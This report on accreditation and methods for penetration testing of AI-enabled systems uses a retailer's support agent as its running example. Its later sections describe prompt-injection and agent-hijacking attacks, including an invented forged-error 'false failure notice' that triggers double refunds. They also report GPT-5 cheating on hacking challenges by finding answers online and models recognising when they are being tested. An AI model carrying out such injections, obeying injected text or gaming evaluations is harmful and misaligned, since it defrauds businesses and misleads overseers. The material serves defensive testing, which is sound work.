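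| PT-AI.3, data | Control where AI tools store and process client data | No leaked address goes to a model in a country the retailer hasn't approved |
| PT-AI.4, offensive content | Prevent unsafe AI-written attacks from running on production systems | A tester reads a generated script before it reaches the live refund service |
| PT-AI.5, findings | Have qualified testers confirm each finding and rate its severity | A tester reproduces the redirected refund before reporting it |
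| PT-AI.6, reporting | Have an expert review the report and the repair advice | Someone checks that a suggested fix won't break honest refunds |

The fifth part could make a difference to what a client receives. In the study of a fuzzer described earlier, human reviewers confirmed only 19 of 312 alarms, so a firm that skipped human review would have sent its client almost 300 doubtful findings. The rule can't help with flaws the AI tool missed, because the tester has nothing to confirm.

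Kucinic adds that Annex B excludes fully autonomous offensive AI and requires human supervision. This is a problem for the ten-day plan, in which the fuzzer runs overnight. People choose the fuzzer's goals and review its candidates, which arguably counts as supervision, but an assessor could also reasonably decide that nobody was supervising it overnight. The retailer should ask the firm how it interprets the rule, particularly if the firm's price depends on running tools overnight.

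More than 50 members had started the process by launch day, according to Simpson. By early September, CREST had accredited ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* names them as Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass.

CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that the launch would be less meaningful if members had to wait months for accreditation. CREST awarded the first accreditations little more than five weeks after the launch. That is enough time to review a firm's documents, but not to see whether its clients got better tests under the new rules.

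### The August scheme: whether a firm can test AI

For the support agent, the second scheme is more relevant. CREST launched Security Testing of AI on 25 August 2026 for firms that test systems built on generative AI and language models. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, lists what CREST assesses:

- the firm's technical expertise and the competence of its practitioners
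- its testing methods, tools and quality controls
- how it identifies risks that are specific to AI
- the evidence it uses to support its conclusions

The scheme covers the whole system, from prompts and retrieval to the downstream software that acts on a model's output. A firm that only tests by typing hostile prompts into a chat window shouldn't qualify. The scheme emphasizes language models, and Tarre's description doesn't mention predictive models, so the retailer would have to ask separately about testing its fraud model for evasion or poisoning.

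A firm must already hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. The prerequisite makes sense because much of an AI-enabled system is ordinary software. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, firms outside CREST can apply too. For penetration testing, CREST reviews how a firm prepares, scopes and carries out a test, what it does after the technical work, and how it stores and destroys the client's information.

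No firm appears to have announced an accreditation under the August scheme by early December 2026, so a buyer who required one that autumn might have found no firm to hire. Tim Reed, technical director of the testing firm Sentrium Security, told Tarre that his company intended to apply, and other firms probably will too. For now, a missing accreditation is weak evidence against a firm, because the firm may be waiting for a decision.

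Buyers can read the requirements themselves. CREST emails its published standards to people who fill in a short form, according to its *Our Accreditation Standards*.

### How CREST checks a firm

A firm applying for CREST membership chooses most of the evidence in its application. According to CREST's *Membership FAQs*, the application forms suggest examples, but each firm should send whatever best demonstrates its approach, with client details removed. CREST reviews the application within six weeks, and a firm that fails can resubmit once.

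Removing client details is reasonable, since a testing firm shouldn't share a client's secrets with a third party. But because firms choose their own evidence, CREST may see only their best work. A firm that has written fifty reports, of which only five are good, can submit one of those five.

CREST's *Accreditation overview* lists the documents applicants supply, including a sample contract, proof of professional indemnity insurance, quality procedures, and policies on complaints and conflicts of interest. CREST reserves the right to audit a firm on site but might not visit every applicant, so the retailer could ask whether an assessor has ever been to the firm's offices.

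UKAS works differently when it assesses a body such as BSI. Its *Overview of accreditation process* (2022) describes interviews, a detailed review of records and "witnessing activities", in which assessors watch the organisation at work. UKAS also carries out surveillance in later years. An assessor who watched a penetration test could notice a tester accepting the agent's polite refusal without checking the payment records, which the firm's written procedures might never reveal.

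CREST's document review does catch some problems that would matter to the retailer, such as inadequate insurance. In an older set of answers for applicants, CREST says it rejects any firm with less than £500,000 of professional indemnity insurance. The retailer would want that cover if a tester accidentally sent out hundreds of real refunds. CREST also says there that it does not mandate a testing methodology, so two accredited firms may test the same agent in very different ways.

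### The people who do the testing

CREST doesn't require individual testers to hold its qualifications. It assesses staff on their skills, experience and any qualifications, and checks that the team has enough knowledgeable people. Firms can also use contractors, who must agree to follow the firm's procedures. A firm could therefore earn accreditation because it has two AI specialists, then send other testers to the retailer.

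The UK's CHECK scheme puts more weight on individuals. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs it for tests of central government, public bodies and critical national infrastructure. The NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* has separate sections on the company, its technical testing methodology and its report writing. Firms must also perform CHECK tests regularly, which helps keep their skills current.

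Martin Walsham, a director at the testing firm AMR CyberSecurity, writes in *Professional standards are evolving* that a CHECK team leader must hold at least a "Principal" title in security testing from the UK Cyber Security Council, and a team member at least a "Practitioner" title. He also argues that a good company can still send a weak tester, which is hard to dispute even though he sells testing services.

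These titles cover security testing in general. Someone could earn one through years of work on networks and web applications without ever attacking a language model. That experience would still help the retailer when the tester examined the refund service or the PDF parser.

Exams on AI security are starting to appear. ISC2, the non-profit behind the well-known CISSP security qualification, plans to offer one in early 2027. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027*, one of the exam's six subject areas covers testing, threats and lifecycle management. The others include governance, data management and secure design, so the exam suits people who run or protect AI systems at least as well as those who attack them. Candidates will need at least four years of relevant experience or certain existing qualifications.

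A practical exam would be better evidence than a written one when hiring a tester. The candidate would get a few hours with a running agent, its logs and a list of actions the agent must not take. To pass, she would have to make the agent take one of those actions, measure how often the attack worked and explain how to stop it. The exam still couldn't test her judgement about a business she had never seen.

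### Threat-led tests of banks

In threat-led penetration testing, testers imitate the criminals or governments most likely to attack an organisation, and they often work on its live systems. It is a form of red-team exercise, and financial regulators are its main sponsors. The Bank of England runs a scheme called CBEST, and the European Central Bank publishes a framework called TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the financial firms that regulators select to undergo these tests at least every three years.

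Article 27 of DORA also requires testers to have technical ability, a good reputation and insurance. They must either be certified by an accreditation body in an EU country or adhere to a formal code of conduct, so accreditation isn't mandatory. None of the article's conditions is specific to AI.

The firms that carry out these tests already use AI heavily. Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (2026) reports on a CREST survey of 26 providers, 81% of which had moved beyond experimenting with AI. But none of the 11 regulated providers that answered questions on the subject let AI carry out testing autonomously. Even if those 11 were a random sample, up to about 24% of regulated providers could allow autonomous testing and a survey this small might still find none. Still, the consistent answer suggests that autonomous testing of banks was rare in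 late 2026.

Requiring human approval for a tester's actions is a reasonable precaution on a live payment system, but it can distort the result. Suppose a criminal's automated tool moves from one system to the next in ten seconds, while a tester has to wait twenty minutes for permission at the same point. The bank's security team gets an extra twenty minutes to notice the alert, so the bank may appear better at detecting attacks than it is. CREST recommends that testers document changes like this and consider how they affect the conclusions.

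CREST's AI rules don't yet fully cover threat-led testing. Its AI Hub page lists requirements for using AI in such tests among its future plans, along with requirements for incident response and threat intelligence. A bank that sees the July accreditation on a firm's website should therefore remember that CREST wrote Annex B for ordinary penetration tests.

### California's register of AI auditors

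A government can also keep a public list of the people who assess AI. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditor misconduct. The bill covers auditors of AI systems in general, whose work may not involve penetration testing.

A register of this kind would help a buyer find out who an auditor is and where to complain. Being listed would be evidence of skill only if the state tested auditors' skill before adding them. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) has a section on possible interventions to support a high-quality assurance market.

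### Does accreditation lead to better tests?

None of the six parts of Annex B measures speed or thoroughness. A firm could satisfy all of them with a slow, shallow test in which qualified people carefully confirmed three minor findings. Accreditation therefore doesn't support the press-release claim by Solusec (2026), one of the first ten firms under the July scheme, that its clients get "faster, more thorough testing", though it may be true.

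Kucinic writes that the new rules didn't alter how Packetlabs performs its assessments, and that "it was a change in how we document those practices." The documentation is still useful to clients, because they can hold a firm to a written promise never to send their data to a public chatbot, whereas an unwritten habit may disappear when a manager leaves.

CREST can enforce such promises to some extent through its complaints procedure. Under its code of conduct, CREST (2022) expects member firms to behave as they described in their accreditation applications. Benson argues that this makes the AI schemes stronger than a voluntary agreement, because CREST can discipline a firm that breaks the rules. According to the older CREST answers, it could remove a firm from its register of members, and the firm could lose a lot of business as a result.

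But complaints are much better suited to misconduct than to missed flaws. If a tester leaks the retailer's data, the retailer has something definite to complain about. If the tester never thinks to put hidden text in an invoice, and a seller uses that trick eight months later, the firm can reply, perhaps truthfully, that it followed its procedures, used a qualified tester and had a senior colleague approve the report. CREST tells applicants that it will judge a complaint against the procedures they submitted, but it lets them decide how much detail to include, so a firm that promised very little can more easily show that it complied.

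Reassessment has similar limits. Firms renew their membership every year, and CREST's *Renewing Membership* describes a renewal form, supporting documents, a newly signed code of conduct and a review based on the information provided. This process should catch a firm that has let its insurance lapse or still has no policy on AI, but it may not catch one whose best AI tester resigned a month after the renewal.

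CREST's fees also create a conflict of interest. Firms pay to apply, and those it approves then pay a joining fee and annual subscriptions, so CREST earns more by accepting a firm than by rejecting it. In the older answers, CREST describes its executives as impartial because they are its own employees. That protects applicants from having a competitor judge them, but membership fees help fund the executives' employer. But as a non-profit, CREST has less reason than a for-profit company to chase revenue, and its reputation would suffer if it accredited incompetent firms.

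Member firms also help to write the rules. CREST developed its AI standards with an industry working group, and in Security Boulevard's *Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard* (2025), a testing firm boasts of its "close collaboration" on the base standard. Practitioners know which rules are workable, so excluding them would be foolish, but they have little reason to propose a test that many of them would fail.

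Another conflict is between the testing firm and its client. The retailer pays for the test and might prefer a short, reassuring report that it can show to customers. Or the firm might sell a filter for injected text and conclude that the retailer needs one. CREST asks applicants for a policy on conflicts of interest, but the retailer is in a better position to notice when the firm recommends a product it sells.

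CREST's announcements of the two schemes, and the press reports on them, cite surveys of how many firms use AI and what clients are likely to ask for, but no comparison of what accredited and unaccredited firms find. The argument that accredited firms run better tests therefore rests on the plausible idea that organised firms do better work.

A researcher could test that idea by building a copy of the support agent with twenty known flaws, giving it to thirty firms for a week each, and counting the flaws each firm found and the false alarms it raised. If the accredited firms did better, this would show that accreditation helps buyers pick good firms. It wouldn't show that accreditation had made them good, because better firms may be more likely to apply. To find out whether accreditation improves firms, the researcher would have to test the same firms before they applied and again a year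 later, and compare their progress with that of firms that never applied.

Buyers currently have to choose a firm without such a study.

 

### Questions for an accredited firm

The retailer can learn a good deal about a firm by asking about matters that accreditation leaves open.

- Which accreditation do you hold? "CREST-accredited" may refer to penetration testing alone, to the July scheme or to the August one. More than 100 organisations have signed CREST's AI Charter, but a signature is only a public promise. Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation* describes two further labels, Pathway and Pathway+, which are stages on the way to full accreditation.
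- Has CREST assessed you against Domain 7 yet? A firm that earned its penetration-testing accreditation before July 2026 may not have gone through a review that included the new rules.
- Who will test our agent, and which similar systems have they tested? The retailer should get the names into the contract, including those of any contractors, and require the firm to ask before it replaces anyone.
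- May we read the procedures you submitted to CREST? CREST would judge a complaint against them, so the retailer should know what they promise. If they hardly mention AI, the retailer can write its own requirements into the contract.
- Which AI tools will you use, and where will our data go? In the CREST survey of threat-led testers, 92% thought that sending client information to an outside AI service required the client's explicit approval. A client can also ask for a test without AI. Packetlabs offers one, but prices it separately.
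- What will your tools do while nobody is watching? A good answer names the person who receives alerts at night and says how quickly that person can stop the tools.
- Can we see a redacted report from a test of an AI agent? The retailer should look for success rates and a list of untested parts.
- Do you sell any product or repair service that you might recommend to us? If so, the retailer may want a second opinion before it buys.
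- Would you agree to a test that includes a flaw we planted? The retailer could, for example, give a copy of the agent an unnecessary permission and tell the firm only that a planted flaw exists. A good tester might miss one through bad luck, so a miss shouldn't settle the matter, but the retailer should ask her to explain what she tried and why she didn't look there.

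## How are test methods kept current as attacks change?

A firm that finds the flaw the retailer planted may still miss an attack invented later. Most testers keep a collection of attacks that have worked before, and a system that resists all of them has passed a useful test. If nobody updates the collection, the same result means less a year later because the test leaves out attacks invented since.

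### Why a fixed set of attacks loses value

Developers train models and filters on known attacks. A model may then learn to reject a particular wording without learning to resist the idea behind it. The known attacks' success rate falls in either case, so it can't show the tester whether the model has become more robust or just familiar with the test. In OpenAI's study, for example, GPT-5.6 resisted all the old human attacks, but GPT-Red could still write new ones that worked.

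Tests can also go out of date when the system changes. If the retailer renames the support agent's refund tool, an old attack that mentions the tool by name may stop working. The tester would then record a pass, even though an attacker would only have to use the new name.

Some attacks are missing from the collection because they weren't possible when it was compiled. If the agent could only read text at the time, the collection will contain no doctored photographs of receipts. Replaying it after the retailer adds image uploads will give the same good score as before, even if the agent accepts doctored receipts.

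### The 2025 agent-hijacking evaluation

In January 2025, NIST's US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much difference new attacks could make. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the work and uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful.

The researchers tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024, on the simulated tasks in AgentDojo. The model resisted known attacks much better than the previous version had, and the strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. The researchers then worked with red teamers at the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded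 81% of the time.

Nobody had changed the model in between, so a buyer who saw only the 11% would have badly misjudged the model. The 81% may be a little high because it comes from the best of several new attacks, but that couldn't explain a 70-percentage-point gap. The attacks also worked on tasks the team hadn't practised on, and in the travel, messaging and banking simulations, so a criminal might succeed without knowing much about the target.

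The team spent several days fixing bugs in the AgentDojo benchmark's scenarios and adding new harmful goals, such as running a malicious program, stealing all of a user's cloud files and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent often complied with these too.

In another experiment, the researchers tried attacks with five harmful goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, fewer than one in a billion would fail 25 times in a row. Some attacks must therefore have failed almost every time. Repeating those is much less useful than writing a different attack.

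Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the figures don't show how easily an attacker could hijack a current model. CAISI has since found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models, and more easily tricked into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, about the 2025 injection contest, reports that some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios. Testers could use these attacks as seeds when a new model comes out. The most capable models weren't always the most robust, so the retailer shouldn't assume that an upgrade will make its agent safer.

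CAISI also published Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which reports three cases in which GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by finding the answer or a walkthrough online. The challenges came from Cybench, a public set of 40. A testing firm that rates its automated attacker on public challenges could likewise overestimate the tool's skill if the tool can find solutions online.

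A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, the company called for methods to deal with this "evaluation awareness" in its response to a NIST request for advice on securing agents. A well-known set of attacks is presumably easier to recognise than an unpublished one.

### How a new technique enters the method

Suppose a tester reads about a new attack, invented for this example, called the false failure notice. After the support agent makes a refund, the refund service's response can include outside text, such as a courier's note. An attacker words the note to look like an error message from the service. The agent concludes that the refund failed and pays it again.

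The tester first writes a short report on what the attacker needs, what the attack could achieve and what evidence there is that it works. Help Net Security's *PR3TACK preemptive framework maps threats before attackers use them* (2026) describes a public catalogue with a similar intake form. The catalogue gives high priority to techniques with working code, medium priority to those with only a technical argument, and low priority to ideas still emerging from research. The false failure notice comes with a working demonstration on another company's agent, so the tester tries it that week.

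She runs it 200 times on a copy of the support agent, each time with a customer who is owed one refund of £40. The agent pays twice in 14 runs, or 7%. In another 200 runs with an ordinary courier's note, the agent never pays twice, so the forged wording almost certainly causes the double payments.

Next, she classifies the technique so that other testers can find it. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI-enabled systems, would list it as indirect prompt injection. This label describes how the text arrived but not how it deceives the model. *SoK* (2026), which classifies injections by how attackers construct them, finds that only three of ATLAS's named techniques for language models and agents describe construction, as does a list of jailbreak strategies. Most of the others describe a delivery channel, a target or a goal. She therefore adds a second label, "faked source". When she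 searches the firm's collection for it, she finds a dozen forged messages from managers but no forged error messages, so the new attack fills a gap.

The note becomes a seed for the fuzzer. To get more than rewordings, the tester writes a mutation rule that also varies the tool the error seems to come from, the type of failure and the field that contains the error. One variant might be a fake error message saying that the handover to staff has failed, to test whether the agent then approves a large refund by itself.

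An oracle that checks only where refunds go would miss this attack, so she adds the rule used in fuzzing the refund service, that total refunds on an order must never exceed its price. She can also apply the rule to payment records from earlier tests, which takes almost no extra work and may reveal double refunds that nobody noticed.

The retailer repairs the flaw by making the refund service reject any payment that would break this rule. The tester then writes two regression tests, which she will repeat to check that the flaw hasn't returned. In one, she sends two refund requests directly to the service and expects it to reject the second. In the other, she sends the false notice through the whole agent and counts how often it tries to pay twice. Those attempts no longer cost the retailer money, but a sudden rise after an upgrade would suggest that the new model is easier to fool.

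Before the firm adds the technique to its standard method, a colleague repeats it from its author's written instructions, because a test that only she can run will be useless when she leaves. The firm reviews the entry every six months and retires it if, for example, couriers' notes no longer reach the model. It shouldn't retire an attack just because it has stopped working. OWASP similarly advises testers to remove attacks whose risk the organisation accepts, but to keep them aside in case its circumstances change.

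### Why some attacks stay secret

Old attacks are useful in a regression set because fixes can stop working, and a new model may be vulnerable to an attack that the old one resisted. These tests take little effort to run because the attacks and oracles already exist. The retailer's developers should have a copy to run before every release.

But once the developers have the attacks, they can tune the agent until it passes. They may do this without intending to cheat, since their job is to fix whatever fails. An independent assessment needs attacks that the developers haven't seen, and the testing firm should report results for old and new attacks separately. If the agent resists 98 of 100 old attacks and 12 of 20 new ones, the combined score is 92%, even though 40% of the new attacks succeeded.

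If the developers have trained the agent on a hundred false failure notices, testing it with a newly worded one will show only whether it has learned to recognise such notices. To find out whether the agent can resist a technique it hasn't met, the firm has to keep every example of that technique out of the agent's training.

A testing firm's unpublished attacks don't stay secret for long. The client needs to see the successful ones to fix the flaws, and those attacks then move into the regression set. If an outside company runs the model, it may also keep the prompts and train on them, so the firm should check the company's terms before sending its best attacks. The firm also needs a steady supply of replacements, which is a significant expense for a small firm.

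A client might reasonably distrust a test that nobody else can inspect. The testing firm could give the client a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of its attack file before the test, and the file itself afterwards. If the file matches the hash, the client knows that the firm didn't alter its attacks after seeing the results. A match doesn't show that the attacks were any good, but the client can judge that from the file.

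### How the shared references change

Testers can use published references instead of discovering every new technique themselves. Besides MITRE ATLAS, these include OWASP's Top 10, which ranks the main risks to language-model applications; OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, which lists requirements a tester can check; and NIST's adversarial machine-learning taxonomy, which defines and classifies attacks. The organisations revise these references in very different ways.

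| Reference | Version and date | A substantive change |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Monthly releases by May 2026; v5.4.0 came out in February 2026, and more updates followed | New techniques for attacking agents, including poisoned tools |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | 2026 edition, 3 August 2026 | Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third |
| OWASP AISVS | 1.0, with 1.01 in development | A first stable set of 191 requirements |
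| NIST adversarial machine-learning taxonomy | SP 2400-102 E2026, initial public draft, 9 November 2026 | A new index of attacks on agents |

ATLAS changes fastest. It grew from 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 84 and 56 that November (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*). EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* gives a later total of 178 techniques, which almost certainly includes sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) also describes a faster process for analysing new incidents. In February 2026, for example, MITRE investigated attacks on the personal assistant OpenClaw, matched them to ATLAS techniques and looked for the steps that attackers depend on most (MITRE, 2026).

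Help Net Security argues that MITRE ATT&CK, the older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general, will always lag behind criminals because it adds techniques only after they have been used in real crimes. This criticism applies less to ATLAS, which also includes techniques that have worked only in research. ATLAS labels these "Feasible", and users can filter the catalogue by maturity. ATT&CK now partly overlaps with ATLAS, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques among the additions in version 20, released on 13 October 2026.

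The OWASP Top 10 is better for setting priorities than for finding new attacks. SC Media reports that prompt injection is still first and sensitive information disclosure second. Excessive agency, now third, means giving an agent more power than its task requires, such as the support agent's permission to redirect refunds. OWASP (2026) says it compared its experts' opinions with thousands of real incidents for this edition. That is a clear improvement, although incident records leave out attacks nobody noticed or reported. Excessive agency may have risen simply because companies now use more agents.

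AISVS is the most convenient for contracts. OWASP locks each stable release in a numbered folder and puts later work in a new one. Major versions can change the chapters, while minor versions add, remove or substantially edit requirements. For example, v1.0-C9.4.3 is the version 1.0 requirement that agents' credentials "rotate on a defined schedule". Without the version number, C9.4.3 could refer to something else after the next release. OWASP's repository page gives no release date for 1.0, so a contract should cite the version number rather than a date.

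*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is the latest draft of NIST's taxonomy. NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agents and is accepting comments until 18 December 2026. Until NIST publishes the final version, testers should cite it as a draft, because the categories may change. The draft uses "SI" (Super Intelligence) where most testers would write "AI", so a search for "AI systems" may miss relevant passages.

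A firm can pick up new techniques from the ATLAS catalogue every month and still compare its results over time if it records which release it used in each test. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) automates part of this by compiling its rules from a snapshot of ATLAS, so they can be rebuilt when the catalogue changes. Someone still has to specify what evidence would show that a particular system has each of the catalogue's general defences. Similarly, the retailer's testers can get an idea from a new ATLAS entry, but they have to write the seed and the oracle themselves.

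Companies that sell AI security products help write some of these references. MITRE developed several agent techniques with Zenity, an agent security vendor that also backs the OWASP list. Vendors see many real attacks, so their help is valuable, but they may pay most attention to the threats their products address. The retailer should still base its tests on its own list of assets.

### What should trigger a retest

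OWASP recommends running attack tests regularly and at least before deployment. A full test after every update would cost too much, so the size of the retest should depend on what has changed.

| Change | What could go wrong | A sensible minimum |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Old attacks may work again, and new ones may appear | Repeat the whole regression set and run the fuzzer overnight |
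| New prompt | A rewritten instruction may weaken a refusal or break honest refunds | Repeat the attacks and honest requests that depend on it |
| New tool | A harmless mistake may become a theft | Attack the tool directly, then try to reach it through the agent |
| New data source | Outsiders may have a new place to plant text | Find out who can write to it, then plant a marked document |
| New permission | An attack that already works may do more damage | Test the new limit and rate old findings again |

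The last row is easy to overlook because the agent may behave as it did before. Earlier, the testers gave a low rating to an attack that made the agent request a £5,000 refund, because the refund service rejected the request. If the retailer raises the limit to £5,000 for business customers, that finding becomes serious without any change to the model.

Annual testing would miss many such changes for months. If the retailer updates its agent every two weeks, it will make about 25 updates between tests. A flaw that appears at a random point in the year will be present for six months on average before the next test. A regression test after each update could find a familiar flaw the same day.

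The retailer still needs a full test, perhaps once a year, because small changes can each pass their own retest and be dangerous together. For example, a new data source may let outsiders plant text, and a tool added four months later may give them something to steal. Criminals can also invent an attack while the system stays the same, so the publication of a relevant new technique should trigger a retest, just as an update does.

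The company that runs the model may update it under the same name, so the retailer won't always know that it has changed. The retailer can watch for this by repeating a few attacks on a fixed schedule. If an attack that usually succeeds in 5 of 100 runs succeeds in 15, the probability of a jump that large by chance is less than 1 in 1,000. The retailer should then ask the model's provider what changed, and run the full regression set without waiting for an answer.

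### How often testers test AI systems now

The best available figures on current testing habits come from a vendor survey of 158 security practitioners, *AI pentesting in 2026* (Pentest-Tools.com, 2026), conducted on 17 and 18 June 2026. Of those surveyed, 49.4% tested AI systems only when a client or other stakeholder asked, and 25.9% tested them regularly. Another 17.1% expected to start within a year, while 7.6% neither tested AI systems nor expected to.

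The survey counted practitioners, not systems, so it doesn't show that most AI systems "get tested only when someone asks", as the report says. One respondent might test fifty systems a year and another two. Testing on request isn't necessarily a bad sign. A consultant can't attack a client's agent without being asked, and a well-run retailer might request a test after every major change.

The survey has other limits. Pentest-Tools.com included only people who already used AI-assisted tools for security testing, so the share who test AI systems may be lower in the profession as a whole. Only 18% of respondents were penetration testers or red teamers, and 22% were IT managers. Even if the 158 had been a random sample, the true share who test only on request could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 57%. The company sells testing tools, so it would benefit if readers tested more often.

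More frequent testing would create work that many teams aren't ready for. Only 20.3% of respondents had a workflow for checking more than 500 AI-generated candidates from a single engagement. A regression set produces far fewer doubtful results than a new search because each attack already has its own oracle. The retailer could run the regression set after every update and save the broader searches for new models, new tools and the annual test.

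If its testers work only on request, the retailer has to make sure somebody requests the test. It can list the events that trigger a test in its contract with the testing firm. It can also add a step to its release process so that a developer can't give the agent a new permission until someone has recorded which tests to repeat.
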